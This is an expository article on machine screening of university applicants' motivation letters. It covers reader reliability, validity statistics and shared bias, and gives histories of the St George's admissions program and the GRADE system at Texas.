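# Machine Screening of University Applicants' Motivation Letters in Place of Human Readers

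## What a motivation letter is meant to show and how its score is judged

A motivation letter explains why an applicant wants a place at a university. The term is used in continental Europe, while British applicants write a personal statement, Americans an admissions essay, and applicants to graduate programmes a statement of purpose. Admissions staff or faculty members read these texts, often score them against a rubric (a written scale of what a letter must contain to earn each score), and weigh the result alongside grades, test results and references. Some universities have handed part or all of the reading to machine readers, which are programs that score a letter from its text. Comparing such a program with the people it replaces requires some idea of what the letter is for and a way to judge whether a score is sound.

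### What universities ask for

The continental European letter is the most closely tied to a single programme. *How to write a motivational letter for a European university* (Reznyk, 2025) describes a text of one to one and a half pages, laid out as a formal letter. The applicant connects their academic record to specific things the programme offers, such as a research seminar or syllabus topic, and selects the activities that best suit the university's profile. So the letter mainly shows how well the applicant fits, and also how much effort they put into learning about the university.

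A British personal statement can't be tailored very well to one university, because the same text goes to every university the applicant has chosen. *The new personal statement for 2026 entry*, guidance from UCAS, the country's shared application service, lists three questions: why applicants want to study the subject, how their studies have prepared them for it, and what they have done outside education that helps. The answers can total up to 4,000 characters.

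The American application essay need not mention a field of study. Students apply to many colleges at once through a shared platform, the Common Application, whose main essay runs from 250 to 650 words. College Transitions' *How to Approach the Common App Essay Prompts in 2026-27* reproduces one prompt for students with a background, identity, interest or talent that they feel their application must include. An essay on that prompt can reveal an applicant's character, circumstances and command of prose without explaining why they chose chemistry, for example.

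A statement of purpose is closer to a job application, in that applicants explain what they want to work on and what equips them to do it. Some undergraduate schemes ask for one too. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes about 1,200 such statements, submitted for one year's intake to an undergraduate research programme at Purdue University in Indiana.

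Before the three-question format arrived, Fryer and Jones (2023) surveyed 113 British admissions staff for *How do Admissions Professionals use the UCAS personal statement?* Of 68 answers about particular courses, 88% mentioned using the statement to check the applicant's interest in the course, 65% to look for mitigating circumstances or other context, 40% to assess academic potential and 29% to assess work experience. Only 21% mentioned assessing language skills, and 12% looking for broader traits such as leadership. The sample is small and leans towards the research-intensive Russell Group universities, but the 65% figure matters for automated reading. An illness in the family changes how a reader sees the grades but doesn't earn points itself, so a machine that returns only a number loses that information.

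### From letter to decision

Universities that score letters formally tend to follow a similar routine. Staff agree on a rubric and practise on sample letters. One reader, or two working separately, then scores each letter. If two readers' scores differ by more than a set margin, a third reader also scores the letter, and the office records an average or a total. Staff add the score to the applicant's file, and someone makes a decision based on the whole file.

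Nearly all selective American colleges judge the whole file in this way, which they call holistic review. Klasik (2025) points out in *College Admissions* that colleges weight the parts differently. An essay that makes up for a middling transcript at one college may therefore not help at another. Most American colleges, however, accept most of their applicants. The three most competitive categories in a 2019 rating covered 21% of colleges and 11% of enrolments.

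British admissions officers often read statements much less closely. In Fryer and Jones's survey of admissions officers, the median time per statement was two minutes, and 39% of statements got one minute or less. Several officers volunteered that they read only the statements of applicants whose grades already qualified. A machine would therefore sometimes replace two careful scorings and sometimes only a skim, so one that compares poorly with careful scoring might still be an adequate substitute for the reading it replaces.

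The volume of applications makes careful reading hard to sustain. In *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) counted 10,786,782 first-year applications through the Common App, 6% more than a year earlier, from 1,527,328 applicants. Since 2016–17 the number of applicants has grown by 70% and the number of applications by 154%, because each person now applies to more colleges, about seven on average. Part of the growth comes from colleges joining the platform, but applications per member college have also risen, from roughly 6,100 in 2016–17 to about 9,400. In the new season, Palmer (2026) reported in *Will More International Students Enroll Next Year?* that 913,107 domestic students had applied by 1 November 2026, almost the same as a year before, along with 78,986 international students, up 9%.

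### Where a machine can enter

A machine can serve as a second reader, scoring letters that a person also scores. If the two scores differ widely, another person reads the letter. Virginia Tech replaced one of its two human readers with a machine in this way. A machine can also be the sole first reader. It scores and ranks every letter, and people then start from the top or check the doubtful cases. Or it can make the decision itself, admitting or rejecting applicants without human review.

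These jobs carry different risks. When the machine is a second reader, a person has also read the letter and may catch its mistake. When it is the only first reader, its mistake may never be noticed, because letters near the bottom of the pile get little attention. Ranking can also amount to deciding, because if staff open only the top third of the pile, everyone else is in effect rejected.

So far, machines that "replace" human readers have mostly served as the second reader or the only first reader. At Purdue, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow instructions to score a letter, did the first reading, and a coordinator then reviewed the results in about four hours. In earlier years, Aggarwal and colleagues write, it took several weeks to recruit and train human graders and reconcile their scores. It is less clear how many colleges let AI make final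 decisions. In a letter of September 2026, the US House Committee on Education and Workforce noted that some colleges describe AI as a supplement to human review, while other reports suggest that some use it for final decisions or are considering doing so. The committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to find out how common these uses are.

Research funders face a similar choice. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) judged that the correlations they found were too weak for language models to replace expert review at the final panel. They thought the scores might help identify the weakest proposals for fast rejection, replace one human reviewer, or check for bias. Of these uses, fast rejection is the one in which a mistake is least likely to be noticed.

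### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far the same letter gets the same score from different readers or on different occasions. Machines can fail on both counts. Language models have given identical texts different scores on repeated runs, and small changes to their instructions can shift the scores too, according to research that Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, review. They also cite figures for people. When two people marked the same work in British psychology degrees, their marks correlated at anything from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the compulsory unit. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.)

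Unreliable readers' scores are also a poor standard for judging a machine. Suppose two readers' scores correlate at only 0.47 because each reader adds random noise to a shared sense of quality. A perfect measure of that quality would then correlate at about 0.69, the square root of 0.47, with either reader's scores. A machine that reaches only 0.69 may therefore already be measuring quality as well as possible.

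Reliability alone is cheap, though. A program that counts words will give the same letter the same score forever. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome such as grades or dropout, and incremental validity is what the score adds to a forecast already made from grades and other known facts. Researchers often measure the addition as a difference in *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for:

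$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{grades + letter}} - R^2_{\text{grades}}$$

If school grades account for 20% of the variation in first-year results, and grades and letter scores together account for 21%, the letter scores add one percentage point. They may still correlate fairly well with results on their own, because good students tend to write good letters. But an admissions office already has the grades, so the letter's value for forecasting is just that added point.

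All of this is hard to measure because universities learn the outcomes only of the people they admit, a problem called range restriction. Suppose letter scores correlate at 0.5 with later grades across all applicants, and the university admits high scorers, so that scores are half as spread out among its students as among applicants. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among students falls to about 0.28, even though the letters are as informative as before. Statisticians can correct for this when they know exactly how selection worked, but holistic review makes that difficult. A student admitted despite a weak letter probably had other strengths, perhaps outstanding grades, and their later success can make weak letters look harmless.

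### Proxies and fairness

A proxy is a feature of the text, such as vocabulary, that stands in for a trait the scorer was never given, such as family income. Klasik lists essays among the parts of an application linked to students' socioeconomic background, though he adds that using them doesn't appear to change the make-up of enrolling classes very much. Human readers can also respond to proxies, but machines may rely on them more. Studies from before the era of language models found that automated scorers could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary, and Corsi and colleagues found in their own data that machine marks tracked linguistic features more strongly than human marks did. Deleting the applicant's name and postcode doesn't remove the proxies in the prose.

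People who call a scoring system fair can mean at least two things. They may mean that the same text gets the same score whoever wrote it, which a university can test for by changing the name on a letter and scoring it again. Or they may mean that a given score predicts later results equally well for different groups, such as applicants from rich and poor schools.

A system can give identical letters the same score and still underrate one group of applicants. If paid coaching improves letters but not later study, coached applicants whose letters score 4 might average 62% in their exams, while uncoached applicants with the same score average 67%. The score then understates what the uncoached applicants can do. Correcting it would mean giving identical letters different scores depending on who wrote them. Improving the reader, human or machine, would not remove this conflict as long as the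 letters themselves reflect coaching.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Researchers who compare a machine reader with a human one often report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, give the standard definition, which simplifies to this:

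$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{total of the squared gaps between the two scorers}}{\text{total expected by chance}}$$

A gap is the difference between the two scores for one letter. The total expected by chance is what the squared gaps would add up to if each scorer used each score as often as they actually did, but the two sets of scores were unrelated. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of five points carries 25 times the penalty of a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, a value near 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement, as *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) explains.

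Now take a machine that always scores two points above the human reader, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Letter | Human reader | Machine reader | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because each step up in the human score comes with the same step up in the machine score. Yet the two never give the same score. To get kappa, it is easiest to use an equivalent form that Vaughn and Justice derive, where *a* and *b* are the two scorers' scores for each of *n* letters:

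$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum (a-b)^2}{\sum a^2 + \sum b^2 - \frac{2}{n}\left(\sum a\right)\left(\sum b\right)} = 1 - \frac{16}{30 + 86 - 90} \approx 0.38$$

How much the two-point difference matters depends on how the university uses the machine. If the machine scores every letter and the university uses only the ranking, the difference does no harm. It does a lot of harm if the university applies a fixed cut-off that it set for human scores. If the machine is the second reader and the tolerance is one point, every letter would go to a further reader.

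Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how varied the letters are. If the same machine uses a 12-point scale to score ten letters that the human reader scores from 1 to 10, kappa rises to 0.80 even though every score is still two points off. This makes it hard to compare kappas from different universities' applicants.

Errors in real machine scores are more complicated than a constant gap. Corsi and colleagues had three language models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities in March 2026. The best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model or set of instructions was best at all three. Every model marked too close to the middle, overrating the weakest work and underrating the strongest. Averaging the models' marks didn't help because they shared this error. Coursework differs from motivation letters,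 and stronger models have come out since, but the same error in admissions would make it harder to tell the strongest letters apart, and a selective university makes most of its close decisions among those letters.

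## Why human readers disagree about the same letter

### What a reader has to infer

To score a letter for motivation, a reader has to guess how much the applicant cares about the subject, and why. The reader has to base this guess on claims about interests, plans and past activities, made by someone who wants a place.

The reasons applicants give for applying don't separate them very well. Wouters, Bakker and colleagues (2014), in *A qualitative analysis of statements on motivation of applicants for medical school*, analysed 96 statements of up to 200 words from applicants to a graduate-entry medical programme in Amsterdam. They distinguished autonomous motivation, which comes from interest in the work or belief in its value, from controlled motivation, which comes from rewards or pressure. Autonomous reasons made up 75% of the total among both selected and rejected applicants. Nobody mentioned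 applying out of guilt or shame, and applicants' descriptions of the programme often echoed the school's published description. The school also used a science test, grades and short interviews, so the comparison can't isolate the statement's effect. Still, when applicants mostly give the same kind of reason, a reader has little to judge except how well each one expresses it.

Some applicants may have no reason to give for their choice. Kimura, Tanemura and colleagues interviewed 15 medical students and doctors in Japan for *What supports applicants' reasons for becoming physicians* (2025), and distinguished the reasons participants believed from the reasons they stated. One theme in the interviews was having no grounds for wanting to be a doctor. The sample is far too small to show how common this is, but an applicant without a reason still has to write a motivation letter.

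Time and advice also shape the letter. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, reported in *Reforming the UCAS* (2022) that applicants from under-represented groups struggled to know what would impress admissions tutors, and that some spent 30 to 40 hours on their statements.

McMaster University's medical school in Canada tested how much the setting matters. *Medical School Admissions* reports that applicants in 2005 wrote one autobiographical submission at home, unsupervised, and another under supervision when they came for interview. According to McMaster University, the home submissions averaged 4.4 against 4.1 for those written on site, and a further analysis found no correlation between the two sets of ratings. The questions and time limits also differed, so outside help is only one possible explanation.

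Letters also differ in what they cover. Niessen and Neumann (2022), in *Using personal statements in college admissions*, scored 806 statements of about 250 words from applicants to a Dutch psychology programme and found that some applicants never mentioned qualities listed on the scoring form. A reader has to decide whether an applicant who doesn't mention career plans has none.

Readers can agree quite well on what a letter mentions. In *A Critical Review of Personal Statements Submitted by Dermatology Residency Applicants*, two readers recorded only whether certain recurring themes appeared in 50 statements, and they agreed 93% of the time. Niessen and Neumann's readers, who judged how suitable the applicant was, agreed much less. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between letters that readers agree on, was 0.32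 for a single reader. About two-thirds of the variation in one reader's scores reflected that reader's own taste, severity or passing mood.

### Where the scatter comes from

Readers disagree partly because they can interpret the question they are answering differently. In that study, one pair of readers gave each statement a single mark out of five for the applicant's suitability to study psychology at the university. One reader might take suitability to mean academic promise, and another a settled career plan. A second pair scored five separate qualities, such as motivation for the discipline, on scales that described what each score required. Their single-reader reliability was 0.50. The pairs were different people, so some of the difference may come from the readers rather than the rubric.

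A rubric can also be too vague to help. *Personal statement versus psychological test as admission to the nursing degree* describes a nursing school's four criteria for personal statements as broad and poorly defined, which made consistent marking difficult.

*Comparing 2 Approaches for the File Review of Residency Applications* (Gawad et al., 2021) reports a small randomised test at the University of Ottawa. Ten surgeons and trainee surgeons reviewed seven applications for residency, the specialist training that follows medical school. Five gave an overall rating to each document in the file, including the personal statement. The other five rated traits such as teamwork and perseverance, using examples of what earned each score. The reliability of the five-reader average was 0.55 for the document ratings and 0.82 for the trait ratings. These estimates are very uncertain because there were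 only seven files, and their 95% intervals are 0.19 to 0.88 and 0.57 to 0.96. Both groups ranked the same applicants first and last but differed on those in the middle, where a programme with few interview slots has to choose.

Readers who understand a rubric in the same way may still differ in severity, with one scoring everybody lower than another does. In a study in *Dedicated Poster Abstracts*, two faculty members and two residents scored all 103 applications to a Canadian residency programme. Faculty averaged 7.6 out of 10 and residents 6.6. Reliability was 0.93 between people at the same level of training but only 0.58 across levels. If a programme with a pass mark of 7 sent some files only to faculty and others only to residents, an average applicant would pass or fail depending on which group scored the file. An office can correct for severity by comparing each reader's average with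 the others', but only if it assigns letters at random or has readers score some letters in common.

Scores can also be skewed by the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences a reader's scores for everything else. Niessen and Neumann found that ratings of writing skill correlated at 0.26 with the combined ratings of the other four qualities on the structured form. Perhaps motivated applicants write more carefully, but fluent prose may also make applicants seem more motivated than they are.

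The McMaster researchers tried to limit halo by changing the order in which readers scored answers. In vertical scoring, a reader scores all of one applicant's answers before starting on the next applicant. In horizontal scoring, a reader scores one question for every applicant, and so carries less of an impression from one answer to the next. Agreement between readers was 0.03 with vertical scoring and 0.69 with horizontal scoring. Horizontal scores also correlated more strongly with applicants' interview results, at 0.44 rather than 0.12 for home submissions and 0.65 rather than 0.28 for supervised ones. Reduced halo may not explain all of this gain. If different people score different questions, more readers contribute to each applicant's total, which also makes the total steadier.

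The applications a reader has just seen may also affect their judgement. For *BiasEye*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven experienced reviewers, who said that their criteria drifted over long, interrupted sessions as they forgot earlier files, and that their judgements shifted with the strength of neighbouring applicants. A middling letter, for example, looks better after three weak ones. The interviews can show that reviewers recognise these problems, but not how many scores the problems change. The team then built software that shows reviewers how their current decisions compare with their earlier ones. In a trial with 20 people, it reduced inconsistent decisions but increased participants' mental workload.

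The weather is a better-measured example of an irrelevant influence. For *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, Simonsohn (2007) obtained the forms for 682 applications to an American university, each reviewed by two people, usually on different days. He matched the review dates to cloud cover records and estimated how much weight reviewers gave to academic and social ratings. In his model, the weight of the academic rating was about 1.8 on cloudy days and 1.5 on sunny days, while that of the social rating was 1.1 on cloudy days and 2.4 on sunny days. Changing the cloud cover from least to most favourable for an application raised its predicted chance of a recommendation by an average of 11.9 percentage points. A more ordinary change of one standard deviation in cloud cover shifted it by 2.7 points.

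Simonsohn checked whether the season could explain this, since winter is cloudier and falls at a different stage of the admissions year. Average cloud cover on the same calendar dates in other years did not predict the decisions. His explanations of why clouds matter, which are less secure, were that they remind people of studying, or that they lower people's mood and so make them more analytical. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, reviewed later studies, some using millions of social media posts, that found little effect of weather on mood. That weakens the mood explanation but not the one about studying. The data also come from one university, where reviewers made only 261 of the 1,364 recommendations on sunny days, and they concern whole files rather than letters. The smaller figure is the better guide to what an applicant might face.

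Reading time varies widely. The reviewers of the 103 residency applications took about 30 minutes per file. *Qualitative information in undergraduate admissions* (Rothstein, 2022) reports that the University of California, Berkeley, hires dozens of temporary readers each spring and expects them to spend a few minutes on each application. British admissions staff spend a median of two minutes on a statement (see the previous section). None of these studies compared hurried and unhurried readers on the same letters, so they can't show how much haste lowers agreement. A reader with two minutes probably relies more on the opening lines and the standard of English.

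Readers who know the rest of an applicant's file may let it affect how they score the letter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a perfect mathematics grade that leads a reviewer to expect excellence elsewhere. Niessen and Neumann prevented this by giving readers only the statement, with names removed. Few admissions offices do this, and an office that uses letters to put grades in context can't. But Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled studies that compared expert judgement with a formula for combining information about applicants, and found that judgement consistently predicted grades and job performance less well. If the aim is to predict performance, it may therefore be safer to score the letter by itself and use a formula to combine that score with the rest of the file.

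Agreement between readers also looks better than it is when the second reader knows what the first decided. At Berkeley the second reader sees the first reader's score and comments. The reviewers in the weather study worked in the same way, and they still disagreed on 119 of the 682 applications, or 17%. Independent readers would probably have disagreed more often. A university that compares a machine with its human readers needs to know whether the second reader saw the first score, because matching that score is harder for a machine that hasn't seen it.

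### Bias that readers share

Readers give the same letter different scores because they differ in strictness and mood and read the letters in different orders. A bias raises or lowers the scores of a whole group of applicants, and readers who share it can still agree with each other.

*Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on what essays reveal about social class. The study covered about 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016, each of whom wrote four essays of up to 350 words. One program grouped words that tend to occur together into 70 topics, and another counted 89 features of style, such as commas, pronouns and long words. The researchers then tested how well each set of measurements predicted applicants' reported household income, using applications they had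 not used to fit the models.

| Predictor | Share of variation in household income explained |
|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% |
| Essay style | 13% |
| Essay topics | 16% |
| Topics and style together | 17% |

The essays held slightly more information about applicants' income than the SAT, a standardised test that critics have long called a wealth test. For example, essays with more on a topic the researchers labelled "seeking answers", which covered questions, books and telescopes, tended to come from richer applicants (a correlation of 0.28). Essays with more on managing time tended to come from poorer applicants (−0.23).

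A reader can therefore reward class without meaning to. Suppose a rubric gives points for intellectual curiosity, and a reader finds it more readily in an essay about the night sky than in one about fitting homework around other duties. If the reader's scores correlate at 0.5 with the "seeking answers" topic, which correlates with income at 0.28, and depend on nothing else connected with income, they will correlate with income at 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14. Richer applicants would then score higher on average, even with names and addresses removed.

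That calculation describes a possible reader, though, because Alvero and colleagues had no essay scores. They say their work can't show how admissions officers judge essays. Among applicants with similar incomes, the essays still explained about 25% to 40% of the variation in SAT scores, so a reader who responds to the features they measured is picking up academic differences as well as class.

In *Non-academic indicators and the Higher Education admissions process*, Jones (2015) describes how he compared the statements of 309 applicants to one department of a British university, all of whom went on to get the same A-level grades. Applicants from sixth-form colleges made three times as many language errors per 1,000 words as those from private schools. Jones attributes the gap to help with writing, although equal grades don't guarantee equal skill in written English. He also cites an earlier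 observation of admissions tutors at work, which found that faulty language drew their attention from content to usage.

The work experience applicants could write about differed even more. One private-school applicant listed a London trading floor, a city law firm and a BBC radio station. A state-school applicant wrote about serving drinks at a sports stadium. A seemingly neutral rubric that gives points for relevant work experience may reward the first applicant for having a family with the contacts to arrange it.

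Jones had no scores from readers either, but Niessen and Neumann point to research on British medical schools that did. It found that applicants from state schools received lower marks for their personal statements than applicants from grammar and independent schools, but later did just as well in medical school. The marks understated how well the state school applicants would do, as in the earlier example of coached applicants.

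Rothstein's Berkeley study used readers' scores and an experiment, but it concerns letters of recommendation, so it provides no direct evidence about applicants' own essays. Berkeley had 10,000 files read twice, once by readers who saw the recommendation letters and once by readers who didn't, so the difference between the scores measures the letters' effect. Applicants from under-represented groups, which here included those with low incomes or parents without a degree, had slightly weaker letters, yet seeing the letters modestly improved their scores on average. Readers seem to have learned about disadvantage from the letters and allowed for it, and they gave less weight to a letter's strength when the applicant was disadvantaged.

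Berkeley instructs its readers to look for evidence that disadvantaged students can succeed, and other universities may not. An earlier analysis of the same pilot, using a different method, found that letters slightly lowered the relative scores of under-represented applicants. Even so, the experiment suggests that bias in the text is not enough to infer bias in the scores. A reader who knows the applicant's background may correct for bias in the text, which a machine that sees only the text cannot do.

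Bias can also favor women. Niessen and Neumann found that readers who didn't know who had written the statements scored women's about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men's. The researchers had predicted that men would use more self-promoting language and get higher marks. The gap shrank by at least half once they allowed for rated writing skill.

### How little the scores predict

Scores for motivation letters predict students' later performance poorly, which gives universities little reason to tolerate disagreement between readers. Niessen and Neumann summarise a 2009 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues, which pooled between eight and ten studies for each outcome. Scores for personal statements correlated at 0.13 with later grades and at 0.09 with faculty ratings. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in grades. Test scores and earlier grades already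 captured most of that, since adding the statement to them raised *R*² by only 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point.

Range restriction, the main difficulty in this kind of research, was negligible in their own Dutch study because the university had collected the statements but hadn't used them to choose students. Among the 627 applicants who enrolled, the statement score correlated at 0.09 with first-year grades and at −0.01 with dropout. The dropout figure is relevant to the suggestion by supporters of letters that they might reveal fit with a programme better than they reveal academic ability. An admission test in psychology correlated at 0.45 with first-year grades. Adding the statement at a tenth of the total weight left that correlation unchanged, and adding it at half the weight reduced it to 0.35.

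The readers' inconsistency explains little of this failure. Random scatter in the scores weakens any correlation, and a standard correction estimates the correlation that perfectly reliable readings would achieve by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. The average of the two impressionistic readers had a reliability of 0.49, so the corrected correlation with grades is 0.09 / √0.49, or about 0.13, which is still weak.

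In the same study, structured scoring raised the reliability of the two-reader average from 0.49 to 0.67, while the correlation with grades stayed at 0.09. By the arithmetic above, the extra reliability should have raised that correlation only to about 0.105, a change too small to detect with 627 students. The unchanged correlation therefore doesn't rule out that structure helps prediction, but the study does show that any benefit on this kind of statement would be tiny. It used short statements, inexperienced readers and a programme that admitted most applicants, so longer letters to a more selective university could predict grades better.

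Personal statements aren't a dependable test of writing either. *The Personal Statement as an Indicator of Writing Skill* (Powers and Fowles, 1996) compared them with timed essays by prospective graduate students. Niessen and Neumann cite it in concluding that universities that want to assess writing should use other tools.

Angela Duckworth, a psychologist who studies the machine scoring of essays, answered critics of the essay in Times Higher Education's *Using AI in admissions 'more equitable and transparent'* (2023). She argued that grades, activities and recommendations have flaws too, and that removing every flawed element would leave nothing. This is a fair reply to someone who demands perfection, but a weaker one to the finding that the statement adds almost nothing to a forecast, since grades are predictive despite their flaws. The better case for letters rests on their other uses.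 Wouters and colleagues, for instance, doubted that the motivation statement was useful for selecting students, but thought that writing one could help applicants make an informed choice, and that applicants valued the chance to tell their story.

### Rubrics, training and more readers

Defenders of human reading can fairly say that much of the disagreement comes from reading letters badly. The Dutch and Ottawa results both suggest that a more explicit rubric helps. Niessen and Neumann add that research on job interviews supports also asking every applicant the same questions and scoring each answer separately. The three questions UCAS now sets are a step in that direction.

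Training may help as well, though the most striking figure comes from another task. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, raters scored the teaching of trainee doctors, and training raised their reliability from 0.04 to 0.64. Training might achieve less with letters, because readers can't observe whether an applicant really wants to be a chemist as directly as they can watch someone teach.

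Adding readers is the most predictable remedy. Suppose that a single reader's scores have a reliability of 0.40. Out of every 100 units of variation, 40 then come from differences between letters that all readers see alike, and 60 from scatter. Averaging two independent readers halves the scatter to 30 units and leaves the 40 alone, so reliability becomes 40/70, or 0.57. With four readers the scatter falls to 15 units, and reliability is 40/55, or 0.73. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result for any number of readers *k*, where *r* is the reliability of one:

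$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In the Dutch study, a single-reader reliability of 0.32 predicts 0.48 for two readers, close to the 0.49 the researchers found. The Ottawa figures are less consistent. Gawad and colleagues report that any two readers could reach at least 0.71 with the trait ratings, but a five-reader reliability of 0.82 implies about 0.65 for two. A university would do well to use the lower figure when planning its staffing.

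Each additional reader improves reliability by less than the one before. If a single reader's scores have a reliability of 0.40, it takes 14 readers to reach 0.90. If four readers each spent ten minutes per letter on 10,000 letters, they would need more than 6,600 hours in total, and this workload is much of the reason machine screening is appealing.

Adding more readers doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose that 10 of the 40 units on which readers agree reflect polish that applicants have paid for, the other 30 reflect the quality the university wants, and the two are unrelated. Averaging more readers' scores reduces the scatter but leaves both the 10 and the 30 units unchanged.

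| Readers | Reliability | Share of variation from wanted quality | Share from paid polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 43% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 55% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 75% | 25% |

Averaging several readers' scores gives a better measure of what the university wants, but it also makes polish account for more of the difference between applicants' scores. Checking whether readers agree won't reveal this problem, because readers agree on polish. The university would have to compare how admitted students who had help polishing their letters perform with how those who didn't perform, and then change what its rubric rewards.

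## London and Texas: programs built to copy past admissions decisions

If readers share a bias, a program that learns from their decisions will learn it too. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used such a program for its first screening of applicants in the 1980s, and the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin used one from 2013 to 2019. Neither program scored motivation letters. The London program used data from the application form, and the Texas developers tried including applicants' statements but left them out. Still, both programs took over some of the reading that people had done, and a program trained on past decisions about letters would learn in the same way.

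### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Staff turned down roughly three-quarters of them on the written application alone, and about 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most applicants' chances depended on the first screening. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the screeners. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how he studied the way he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped to end inconsistencies between assessors, since a program would apply the same rule to everybody.

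In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, put the correlation between the two sets of grades at 90–95%. IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as the share of cases in which the program and the assessors agreed, which is a different measure. The result persuaded the school, and by 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

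The program took its data from the form that applicants sent through UCCA, the forerunner of UCAS. The form didn't ask about race, so the program classed applicants as Caucasian or non-Caucasian by their surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a single applicant. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When he entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, it was 37. Low scores were better, and Evans said the man would get an interview and the woman would not. Collier published this account 34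 years later, but the 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports.

The school had already missed several chances to stop the program. Before the school formally adopted it, a senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. When an internal review picked out the rules on names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, and they reproduced the bias in the earlier decisions.

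Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination. In February 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The Commission decided not to serve a formal notice on the school, and the school offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission recommended that everyone who uses a selection program find out what is in it, that no one person have sole charge of any stage, and that the application form ask about racial origin.

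The last recommendation matters because nobody could check for discrimination without that information. St George's had looked better than most of its rivals because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such figures mean little unless one knows how many people from each group applied. If minority applicants made up 20% of its pool, a school with 12% could be turning away good ones, and a school with 5% could be treating everyone alike if few had applied.

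Lowry and Macpherson also stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. That is probably true of the average applicant's chances. But assessors differ in their prejudices, and before the program an applicant might have been lucky enough to get one who didn't care about surnames. The program gave Franglen the consistency he wanted, which also meant that it applied the penalty every time.

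### GRADE at the University of Texas

Applications to the Texas department's PhD programme rose from about 250 in 2000 to nearly 650 in 2012, while the number of professors available to read them hardly changed. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator) in response. The program learned from 1,467 applications that the department had decided on between 2009 and 2012, and it estimated how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant.

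Its inputs included grades, scores on the GRE (a standardised test for graduate applicants), research area and preferred supervisor. It judged an applicant's previous university by whether professors had classed it as elite, good or other, and by how often the committee had admitted people from there. So if the committee had rejected most applicants from a college, that counted against the next applicant from there.

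The program also counted the words in each applicant's recommendation letters, ignoring their order. It then used a standard technique to condense the counts into 50 numbers that reflected which words tend to occur together. Letters with words such as "best", "award" and "research" pointed towards admission, and letters with "good", "class" and "programming" pointed towards rejection. The developers thought this pattern partly reflected a preference for research potential over technical skill.

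They processed applicants' statements of purpose in the same way, but this didn't improve the predictions, so they left the statements out. Perhaps the committee paid little attention to the statements, or perhaps it valued qualities in them that word counts don't capture. *Is your Statement Purposeless?* (Kanojia, Wani and Bhattacharyya, 2018) later reported 92% accuracy in telling accepted statements from rejected ones. But it used only 50 statements, taken from acquaintances, personal websites and admissions consultants' blogs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a real pool of applicants.

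GRADE combined its inputs by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d)}}$$

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as whether their grades were in the top fifth, and each *w* is the weight the program gives that fact. Training finds the weights that make the program's probabilities best match the committee's past decisions. The developers added a penalty that pushes a weight to zero unless it improves the match enough to offset the penalty. Only 58 of 427 weights were nonzero after training, which made the model fairly easy to understand.

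The program then converted each probability into a score from 0 to 5, like reviewers' scores, and listed the applicant's strongest and weakest points. In 2013, the score determined how much initial reading each of the 588 applications received.

| GRADE score | Applications | Reading required |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Quick check |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Quick check |

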